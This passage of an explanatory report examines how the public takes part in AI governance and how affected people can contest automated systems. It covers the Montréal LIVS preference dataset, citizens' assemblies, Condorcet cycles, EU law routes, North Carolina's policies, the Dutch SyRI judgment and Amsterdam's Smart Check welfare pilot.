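Participants in Montréal had more influence over the categories. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) wanted to train an image generator to help people picture more inclusive streets and parks. They contacted 100 community organisations, and 30 took part over two years, including groups for disabled people, migrants and LGBTQ+ residents.

In a series of workshops, 28 people compared photographs of public spaces and came up with 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. The researchers and participants merged these into 35 criteria. Participants then ranked and refined them until six remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

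Next, 18 people compared pairs of AI-generated images, using a slider to show which image was better on each criterion. The researchers showed them only three of the six criteria at a time, because participants in an early test had found all six too difficult. The final dataset contains 37,710 comparisons across 13,462 images. The researchers used 35,510 comparisons to train the generator and 2,200 to test it.

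The training method, direct preference optimisation, needs a single winner from each pair of images, so the researchers took a majority vote across the criteria when someone preferred one image for safety and the other for inclusivity. Suppose a resident thinks the park on the left looks safer and more comfortable, but the one on the right is more accessible because it has a ramp. The left-hand park wins by two criteria to one, and the generator learns only that its image is better, even if the resident uses a wheelchair and cannot enter that park.

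In the test, people preferred the trained generator's images about 700 times, preferred the original's about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. The trained generator produced clearer paths and more seating, but it did not consistently add ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. It improved most on comfort and invitingness, the criteria people had rated most often.

The training did not use neutral ratings, which could mean that two images were equally good, that the difference was too subtle to notice or that the question made little sense. Mushkani's dissertation, *The urban right to AI* (2026), notes that some criteria depend on cues that images do not consistently show. A picture can show a bench, for example, but not whether the police move homeless people off it.

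### Ontological flattening

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, returns to the Montréal project to describe a problem called "ontological flattening". An AI system's ontology is what it treats as existing, as measurable and as evidence. Flattening occurs when developers turn a meaning that people dispute, or that depends on a place and its history, into a narrow technical category that looks neutral and is hard to challenge. Mushkani sets four conditions:

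1. The original concept is disputed, or depends on its context or history.
2. The system fixes it as a restricted category, proxy, metric or rule for combining answers.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears, or the developers treat it as noise.
4. The people affected have no meaningful way to challenge or revise the choice, before or after the system is in use.

The Montréal project clearly meets the first two conditions, since people disagree about inclusivity and the training turned it into one vote among three. It partly meets the third, because the generator never learned from the neutral ratings, although the researchers kept and reported them. Whether it meets the fourth is uncertain, because participants helped choose the six criteria, but Mushkani could not establish how much authority they had over later revisions and uses. Mushkani therefore describes a remaining risk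 and does not conclude that the project failed.

The conditions separate flattening from the ordinary simplification that every AI system requires. The invented city could measure hardship as "days without payment" if it published its reasons, recorded claimants' objections and let them ask for a different measure. Flattening also differs from error, because the city could count the days perfectly and still measure something that claimants would not call hardship.

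Mushkani also distinguishes two senses in which an AI system may be called pluralistic. Outcome pluralism means that the system produces a range of answers or can adapt to different users. Procedural pluralism means that affected people have authority over the categories, the evidence, how answers are combined and later revisions. A chatbot that discusses a new park from the viewpoints of a cyclist, a parent and a wheelchair user has outcome pluralism, but it lacks procedural pluralism if its developers alone decided that a photograph is enough to judge accessibility.

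Mushkani suggests preserving more of the disagreement in Montréal by training the generator on each criterion separately and reporting how often people were neutral. Some researchers also share authority over categories. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) drew its categories for testing healthcare chatbots from both community data and experts' views.

Mushkani's evidence comes from 11 expert interviews and three projects Mushkani had worked on, all about streets and public spaces. It makes the problem easy to recognise but cannot show how common it is. Nobody has yet tested whether Mushkani's proposed audit, which checks who could challenge each category, leads to better decisions.

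### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen partly by lottery hears from experts, discusses an issue over several days and makes recommendations. The EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss university of technology, held one on AI in November 2025. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organisers sent letters to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days. A lottery weighted to match the population more closely then selected from these volunteers, and 40 took part.

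Participants identified eight clusters of issues, narrowed them to five and wrote 20 proposals. They voted when they disagreed and watched the final edits on a large screen. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a right for authors to stop AI from using their work. No public body had promised to adopt or answer the proposals, which the organisers call a "working basis" for future debate.

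Ireland tried a smaller version from September to December 2024, when a jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare and recommended strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). An Irish parliamentary committee later proposed a national citizens' assembly on AI as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

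Much of the other activity in 2026 was calls for assemblies. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day event on data and AI that spring, and the resulting report recommended a citizens' assembly (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance.

The most ambitious proposal is for a global assembly independent of AI companies and governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that companies and countries would each prefer to slow down together but fear that a rival will race ahead, so they need someone they all trust to confirm that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace. Evaluators who are invited by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. Nobody has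 tried such an assembly, so we don't know whether Washington and Beijing would trust it more.

Assemblies also suit some questions better than others, as Xiyue (2026) discusses in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. In the invented city, an assembly could reasonably decide how many honest claimants it is acceptable to suspend to stop one fraud, but it would need analysts to estimate how many of them each cut-off would affect.

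| Trial | Participants' task | How organisers combined the answers | What changed | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 people wrote and voted on principles | Agreement across two opinion groups | The behaviour of a research model | Researchers and Anthropic |
| STELA, 2022–23 | 44 people discussed chatbot answers | Researchers wrote rules from the comments | A new set of 38 rules | Researchers |
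| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people ranked answers | Researchers and models looked for shared disagreements with the Spec | Some wording in the Spec | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Montréal, 2023–25 | Residents chose six criteria, and 18 people compared images | Majority vote across criteria | A research image generator | Researchers |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people wrote proposals | Discussion and votes | A published report | Participants on the wording, public authorities on any action |

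### When majorities go round in a circle

All these trials had to combine many answers into one result. Suppose the invented city holds an assembly of 99 residents to decide which harm its rules should treat as most serious. The residents form three groups of 33, and the members of each group agree with each other.

| Group | Worst harm | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Lost income | Lost privacy | Fraud |
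| Taxpayers | Fraud | Lost income | Lost privacy |
| Privacy campaigners | Lost privacy | Fraud | Lost income |

The city asks the assembly to compare the harms two at a time:

- **Lost income or lost privacy?** Claimants and taxpayers choose lost income, which wins 66 to 33.
- **Lost privacy or fraud?** Claimants and privacy campaigners choose lost privacy, which wins 66 to 33.
- **Fraud or lost income?** Taxpayers and privacy campaigners choose fraud, which wins 66 to 33.

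The assembly considers lost income worse than lost privacy, lost privacy worse than fraud, and fraud worse than lost income, each by a two-thirds majority. Its ranking is circular even though each resident's ranking is consistent. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

The chair can now determine the result by choosing the order of the votes, so Bell and Osman could each chair a meeting that looked fair and get the result they wanted. If the assembly first compares lost income with lost privacy, lost income wins and then loses to fraud. If it first compares lost privacy with fraud, lost privacy wins and then loses to lost income. If it first compares fraud with lost income, fraud wins and then loses to lost privacy.

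Giving two points for a first place and one for a second does not help, because all three harms get 99 points. If two taxpayers replace two claimants, fraud gets the most first choices and wins a simple vote for the worst harm. But 64 of the 99 residents would still consider lost privacy worse than fraud.

The same thing can happen within one person's answers in Montréal. A resident might rank three images A, B, C for safety, B, C, A for comfort, and C, A, B for inclusivity. Two of the three criteria then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. If the researchers used these majority comparisons to train the generator, the training data would be contradictory even though the resident ranked the images consistently on each criterion.

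An organisation that claims to have found "the public's values" has to say which people it asked, what it let them compare and how it combined their answers, because different choices might have led it to find different values in the same public.

Public input can still be meaningful. If all three groups had considered paperwork the least serious harm, almost any sensible method would have put it last. Anthropic's participants agreed on a lot, with the median statement about as divisive as one that 80% of voters support and 5% oppose. But they voted on each principle separately, so the researchers could not have found a cycle. A person can agree that an AI system should protect privacy and that it should prevent fraud without saying which matters more when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

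### Who sets the agenda

Organisers can influence the result before anyone votes. OpenAI chose the prompts, Google DeepMind chose the conversations, and the researchers in Anthropic's trial wrote 21 statements to start the discussion. Huang and colleagues reply that participants in a pilot without starting statements were confused and suggested ideas the researchers could not use. They also doubt that 21 statements out of 275 made much difference.

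That is a good defence of the examples, but the researchers' decision about what was irrelevant is harder to defend. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Users would probably want to decide whether an AI system should inform on them, and a developer could later give the system the ability to do so.

The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to detect a sponsor's influence. The EPFL AI Center hosted it, helped to pay for it and supplied its main expert speaker. Participants then proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example, and on average left with a more favourable view of AI. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Before the assembly, 57% of questionnaire respondents already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, so participants might have made the same proposal under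 a different host, but EPFL's stake in research budgets makes this harder to believe.

A sponsor can also leave out the biggest questions. None of the companies' trials asked whether the company should build more powerful models or sell them to armies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI helps choose bombing targets. It adds that a very thorough company document can make such questions look settled.

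### Who is missing and who loses the vote

People who can spare four days tend to differ from the wider public. In Switzerland, 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The lottery more than corrected this, reducing the share to 38% in the final group, but it could not correct for the roughly 90% of people who never answered the letter. Very few participants were unemployed, and most said their households had enough money, so the assembly included few people like the suspended claimants in the invented city.

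Anthropic's researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI from their trial because a pilot that included them had produced poor data. This left a gap, since someone who has never heard of a chatbot can still lose a benefit because of a fraud score.

Even a perfect random sample may miss the people most at risk. If a community makes up 2% of the population, a random group of 40 has about a 45% chance of including none of its members. A sample of 1,002 would include about 20, who would lose almost every vote. Suppose all 20 reject a rule that everyone else supports, and they are spread evenly across the two opinion groups. Anthropic's formula would give the rule a score of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.723. The formula protects people who vote differently on many subjects, but not a small minority whose only unusual opinion is about the rule that harms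 them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is partly accurate, but a large opinion group could block a principle that most people supported.

STELA avoids the problem by recruiting from groups with a history of marginalisation and retaining their separate concerns. However, its rules may conflict with one another, and its 44 participants cannot represent all American women, let alone the other three communities. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes a policy brief urging the EU to consider overlapping disadvantages, such as disability and ethnicity, when it designs assemblies. Better recruitment would help minorities to be heard, but the majority could still outvote them.

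Some organisers would limit what a majority may decide. Bergman and colleagues think experts may have to overrule public rules that conflict with human rights. Mushkani would also exclude some views, such as a definition of safety that treats marginalised people's presence as a danger. But he wants whoever excludes a view to publish the reasons and allow appeals. A city could instead let a panel of claimants pause any rule that stops payments. Bell would worry that the panel might block every measure against fraud, so the city could let it only require a second council vote.

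### Participation as publicity

A company can gain a reputation for listening without giving up any control. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, where people can speak, from co-design, where they influence the categories, and from real powers such as a veto or a right to a reply from a named decision-maker. OpenAI's trial and STELA were consultations. Anthropic's participants and the Montréal residents helped write the principles or criteria, but they could not stop anyone from using the result in a way they disliked.

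Companies have a reasonable case for keeping a veto. They are responsible for their products, and OpenAI's participants, who saw at most 20 prompts each, had no way to judge the risk of mass manipulation. Both companies published data from their trials, so outsiders can check how they interpreted the answers. OpenAI changed some of its rules and admitted that it had rejected other proposals, which suggests that its trial was not purely a publicity exercise.

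But a company can keep a veto and still be obliged to respond to participants. The invented city, for example, could promise before its assembly meets that within three months the council will either adopt each proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. The council would keep the final say, but residents would know whom to ask if nothing happened.

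## What happens when affected people challenge AI systems and rules

Most people never attend an assembly or answer a consultation about an AI system. They learn about its rules when a decision goes against them, and they might then challenge any of three things.

Reid, whose payment the invented city suspended because he scored 84, can challenge the decision by proving that he is entitled to the money. He can challenge the system by arguing that the model suspends too many honest people. Or he can challenge the idea of harm behind it, by arguing that a month without income is a penalty and that the city was wrong to treat it as an inconvenience.

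A successful challenge to one target may leave the others unchanged. Even if the city repays Reid within a week, its cut-off stays at 80, and the next honest claimant who scores 84 also loses her income. The city could even scrap the model and let clerks suspend people on suspicion, without changing its view of how much a suspension harms them.

### What European law lets people challenge

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mostly concerns single decisions. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes it as a general ban on fully automated decisions that have legal effects on people or affect them in a similarly significant way. The ban has exceptions, for instance when national law authorises such decisions, but these require safeguards, such as the chance to have a person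 review the decision.

The invented city suspends people as soon as they pass the cut-off, so Reid could probably rely on Article 22. Amsterdam's welfare applicants would have found that harder. The Municipality of Amsterdam states in its register entry for Smart Check that the pilot involved no automated decision-making, because employees checked the model's labels and made the final decisions.

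Adding a human does not always take a system outside the ban. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily. If the city's clerks approved 99 of every 100 suspensions, Reid could argue that the suspensions were still automated decisions.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states left the change out.

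Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that people "consider to have an adverse impact" on their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because of the word "consider", Reid can ask for reasons without first persuading the city that it harmed him. The city must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right does not cover safety systems for roads, water, gas, heating or electricity, or cases where other EU law already provides it.

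The city could tell Reid that he scored 84 and the cut-off is 80, then refuse to discuss why the cut-off is 80. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, recommends in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the EU link explanations to enforcement and redress.

Article 85 is better suited to challenging a system. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority that supervises the market, even if the system has not affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to any particular result.

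Reid also probably could not use Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification, which the EU has postponed. In mid-2026 several member states had not yet appointed the authorities they needed to supervise AI systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Reid cannot use any of these articles to argue that the Act itself defines harm too narrowly. The Act leaves that question to lawmakers and to the Commission, which must regularly review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. In its first review, published on 22 May 2026, the Commission identified a possible gap for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, saw no immediate need to change the high-risk list, and thought it was too early to assess how the bans were working. The duty to review the lists belongs to the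 Commission, so a claimant can write to it but cannot make it reconsider a definition.

| Route | A single decision | A system | The idea of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if fully automated | Indirectly | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation only | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Indirectly | Yes, if someone has broken the Act | No |
| AI Act, regular reviews | No | No | Yes, but affected people cannot invoke them |

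### Who can see and who can challenge North Carolina's systems

The US state of North Carolina has made more progress in monitoring its own AI systems than in letting residents challenge them. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study by Gaikwad and colleagues, examines how this happened. The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, five before the state released its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also studied 49 documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina. A language model suggested how to classify passages and researchers checked its suggestions, but only humans judged which provisions were binding.

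Gaikwad and colleagues propose asking four questions about any law or policy:

1. Who is affected?
2. What harm is tracked?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

The first two questions concern what the government records, and the last two concern what an affected person can do. A policy that answers only the first two can help officials monitor their systems, but it gives residents nothing to use.

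An agency's duty may do little to protect people if they cannot enforce it. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework directs state agencies to notify people who may be affected by their use of AI, but under its own terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state. A person who never receives a notice therefore cannot use the framework to demand one, and probably won't know that it is missing.

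| Protection for a benefits claimant | Status in September 2026 | Can the claimant invoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the state's AI systems | In effect | No |
| Notice that an agency uses AI | In effect as an agency duty | No |
| Public feedback channel | Recommended for December 2026 | Not yet |
| Disclosure of AI in benefits decisions | Recommended for March 2027 | Not yet |
| Staff who can pass concerns upwards | Recommended for December 2027 | Not yet |
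| Ordinary benefits appeal | In effect | Yes |

Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first governance". A claimant can already appeal to the county, then to the state and then to a court, so the state could reply that the last row of the table is the one that matters. These appeals work well for someone who can prove entitlement with a payslip. They are less helpful to someone whose records the model misread, because a person who doesn't know about the model has little reason to question it.

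Inventories came first because a governor can order agencies to list their AI systems, but only the legislature can let residents sue, and the two relevant bills have not moved since 2025. An existing office can also handle an inventory, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. One council member said that the strategic roadmap makes recommendations, while the budget sets mandates.

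Different harms also receive different remedies. North Carolina has made it a felony to create AI-generated sexual images of identifiable minors, and people depicted in realistic private images made with AI can sue and have the images destroyed. Both laws, like the EU's nudification ban, deal with an identifiable offender and victim. The roadmap addresses harm from the state's own systems through recommendations. It describes the danger of AI in benefits decisions as a threat to their "integrity" and does not mention claimants who go without money.

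The people who might have objected to that wording were largely absent. "The big gap is the average North Carolinian," one council member told the researchers. Another heard more from companies selling AI than from constituents.

Protections that exist only as instructions to officials can also disappear quickly. A 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to notify people when using AI, and to offer an opt-out, human review and an appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out. Agencies still had to keep inventories of their AI systems, as they had since December 2020, but no longer had to tell the people affected about them.

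Legislation is harder to undo, though it can also be delayed, as the EU's postponements show. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026. The new law will entitle consumers to notice, correction and human review from January 2027, but only the state's attorney general will be able to enforce it. This is stronger protection than North Carolina's unenforceable notice, but weaker than a right that residents can take to court.

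Gaikwad and colleagues worry that visible measures could make people trust a system before anyone can challenge it. A legislator who sees an inventory and a published roadmap might conclude that the state has dealt with AI. Gaikwad and colleagues have not shown that this happens, but they explain how to check. If the feedback channel opens with a named official who can act on complaints, the state was probably introducing its measures in stages. If officials cite their public lists as a reason to delay new rights, the worry was justified.

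The study covers one state closely and includes only one report from each of the other 18, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. The researchers did not interview residents or measure whether anyone had been harmed. An agency duty can also work well without a matching right. HMRC's simplified payroll check, for example, helped people who might never have complained.

### The case against SyRI

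The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies could ask a minister to combine their records from 17 categories, such as work, tax, housing and civic integration. A risk model assigned points for certain indicators. If the total passed a cut-off and an analyst agreed, the minister could issue a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating.

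The report could stay on file for two years, and the police could ask to see it. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about the report, although people could ask whether the register contained one on them.

In March 2018 a coalition sued the Dutch state. The coalition included human rights lawyers, privacy groups, an association representing psychotherapists and their patients, two well-known writers, and the National Client Participation Council, which represents people who use benefits agencies. A trade union federation joined later.

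The Hague District Court rejected the claims of the two writers because they had not shown that SyRI was likely to have processed their data. The court also turned away the National Client Participation Council. It accepted that the council had an interest in the outcome, but under Dutch law the council was a consultative body without legal personality, so it could not sue. The case therefore continued on behalf of the other organisations, without the body closest to benefit claimants.

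The court agreed with the government about the purpose of SyRI. It accepted that fraud weakens the solidarity on which social security depends, and cited uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The coalition argued that SyRI had produced no results and that stricter checks on new applications would solve the real problem. The court replied that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, and that there was too little evidence that better checks would make it unnecessary.

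The government lost because nobody outside it could examine how SyRI worked. The government described the model as a simple decision tree but kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. The judges could not tell whether the description was right or whether the model linked low income or a migration background to fraud. The risk of such a link was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined.

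In February 2020 the court ruled that the law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. But it left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for keeping the model secret. A government might therefore still be able to hide its indicators from fraudsters if, for example, an independent reviewer could inspect them.

The judgment removed SyRI's legal basis, and the government did not appeal. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, who had submitted a brief to the court, called the result a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law. But the victory was limited to SyRI. The court left in place the general law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud, and it refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data. Because the court accepted SyRI's purpose, a more transparent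 law with the same aim might survive.

The judgment also did little to clarify Article 22 of the GDPR. The coalition argued that a risk report was a prohibited automated decision. The court agreed that such a report significantly affected a person's private life, even if it led to no penalty, but decided the case without ruling on whether Article 22 applied.

### Smart Check and an objection to its purpose

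Amsterdam tried to avoid the faults of earlier Dutch fraud algorithms when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can explain, and it later listed the system in a public register. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and that all three approved the project.

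The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. Officials first presented the plan in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, recalls that the council wanted to know whether the plan was "to my advantage or disadvantage". After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

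The council objected to parts of the design. For example, it thought that using an applicant's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. But it also objected to screening applicants in this way at all, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and it considered using everyone's data disproportionate. At that rate, the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent ones, and the city would have processed the data of more than 1,500 honest applicants to look for them.

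The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project, treating an objection to its purpose as a list of faults to correct. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion in that group". Council members could have replied that their emotion came from knowing what an investigation was like.

Tests in May 2022 supported the council's concern about bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Data scientists corrected this by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. In the 2023 live pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

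Accounts differ on how accurate the model was. The journalists, who obtained versions of the model and data from the pilot, report that the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed checking. The project summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. Both accounts say the city could not rule out discrimination. The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists greater accuracy and more equal treatment among the model's advantages.

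In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project because of the possible discrimination, and the elected city council later agreed. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later said of using AI to assess applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore."

The summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project's development. The Participation Council changed the model, and its concerns resembled those that eventually ended the project. But the city stopped because it could not show that the system was fair, whereas the Participation Council had opposed even a fair version. If the pilot had found no bias, the city might well have continued despite the Participation Council's objection to the system's purpose.

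Unfair treatment continued after the pilot ended. The city returned to decisions by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on this bias but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet was not surprised, because her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with heavy paperwork, officials' distrust of claimants and benefits that did not keep up with living costs. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

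Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city against Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In the invented city, such an algorithm would help Shah, who has never heard of her supplement. It could use much of the same data as a fraud model, but it would flag unclaimed benefits as the errors to correct.

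### Authority held by communities

The Participation Council could give advice, but it had no power over the data or the model. Many Indigenous peoples seek that power over data about themselves. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were a response to the open-data movement, which had focused more on making data easy to find and reuse than on who would control it or benefit from it.

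Māori data governance applies similar ideas in New Zealand. Its advocates regard data about Māori people, language and land as a taonga, a treasure that the community has a duty to protect. They argue that Māori should help decide what data public agencies collect and how they use it, rather than only object as individuals after an agency has decided.

This kind of authority can extend to defining harm, because the community decides what counts as misuse. Suppose the invented city wanted to train its fraud model on housing records from such a community. Even if the model were accurate and unbiased, the community's representatives could refuse because they thought it wrong to use records of who lives with whom against their own families. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, each person would have to wait for a decision and challenge it separately.

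Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has shown that a community can build useful technology while keeping control of its data. In 2018 it invited Māori speakers to record phrases in their language and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to develop speech recognition and controlled who else could use them. But the community collected that data itself. A government that already holds people's tax and benefit records needs their cooperation less, and neither the CARE principles nor the Māori proposals are legally binding in themselves.

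Communities in the Loop tried to give residents of Austin, Texas, more influence over the city's use of AI. The organisation Measure ran the project with the city and the Austin AI Alliance, as Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*. About 409 residents took part in five meetings between 2025 and 2026, and Measure turned their contributions into public briefs about how the city should govern AI. Measure's twelve-step "CARE Model" is unrelated to the Indigenous CARE principles.

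The project starts from the idea that people close to a harm often notice it first but institutions do not believe them. Amsterdam fits this description, since the Participation Council warned about discrimination before the city's first tests and the project manager attributed its opposition to emotion. Styles and colleagues also argue that residents need to take part early enough to pause or redirect a system.

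The results in Austin are hard to judge. Styles and colleagues say the briefs "directly informed" recommendations for city policy, but they do not name a rule that the city adopted or a system that it changed. Styles also founded Measure, so this account comes from the people who ran the project. They call the residents "cogovernors" but do not describe any power the residents had to stop the city. They themselves say that questioning becomes symbolic if it cannot change anything. Thirteen community organisations are still testing a version of the method on AI-generated research materials.

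### What challenges cost and whom vetoes affect

SyRI and Smart Check are well known partly because the people who challenged or investigated them had resources. The SyRI coalition had a lawyer and several established organisations, and Dutch law lets such groups sue in the public interest. The journalists in Amsterdam had public records and a city willing to share its model. Elsewhere, a wrongly flagged claimant may borrow money, prove entitlement and never find out why they were flagged. Studies of well-known disputes miss these claimants, as well as complaints that an official settled by phone.

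The SyRI case took more than 22 months, and the losing government had to pay €3,250.51 towards the other side's costs. A claimant with rent due on Friday cannot wait that long, even if a charity pays the lawyer. *Governing AI*, a September 2026 analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that every debate about AI should consider who enforces people's rights and whether everyone has equal access to that enforcement. People from the justice sector were mostly absent from the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

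One way to lower the cost of a challenge is to let affected groups stop a system before they need a lawyer. If the Participation Council had held a veto in March 2022, Amsterdam would have saved part of its €535,000 and kept nearly 1,600 applicants out of an experiment. But the city also tested its caseworkers for bias while developing the model, and an early veto might have left that bias unmeasured. The city has not yet shown that it will do anything about the bias.

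A veto can also block a system that other people need. Suppose the invented city proposes an algorithm that searches tax and health records for people with unclaimed benefits, and a panel of current claimants rejects it because they don't trust the city with the data. Their fear is reasonable, because the city could later use the same records to look for fraud. But Shah would lose the chance of a supplement, and she couldn't argue her case to the panel because she doesn't know she may be entitled to the money.

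The panel's authority could depend on what the system does to people. A veto is easiest to justify for a system that can take away someone's income, since the panel's members would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. If a system only offers help, the city could let individuals opt out and give the panel a veto over any later use of the data against them. Bell would still object to a veto over systems that can take away income, because taxpayers and other claimants share the cost of fraud that the city fails to stop. Osman would have to explain why one group should be able to impose that cost on the others.
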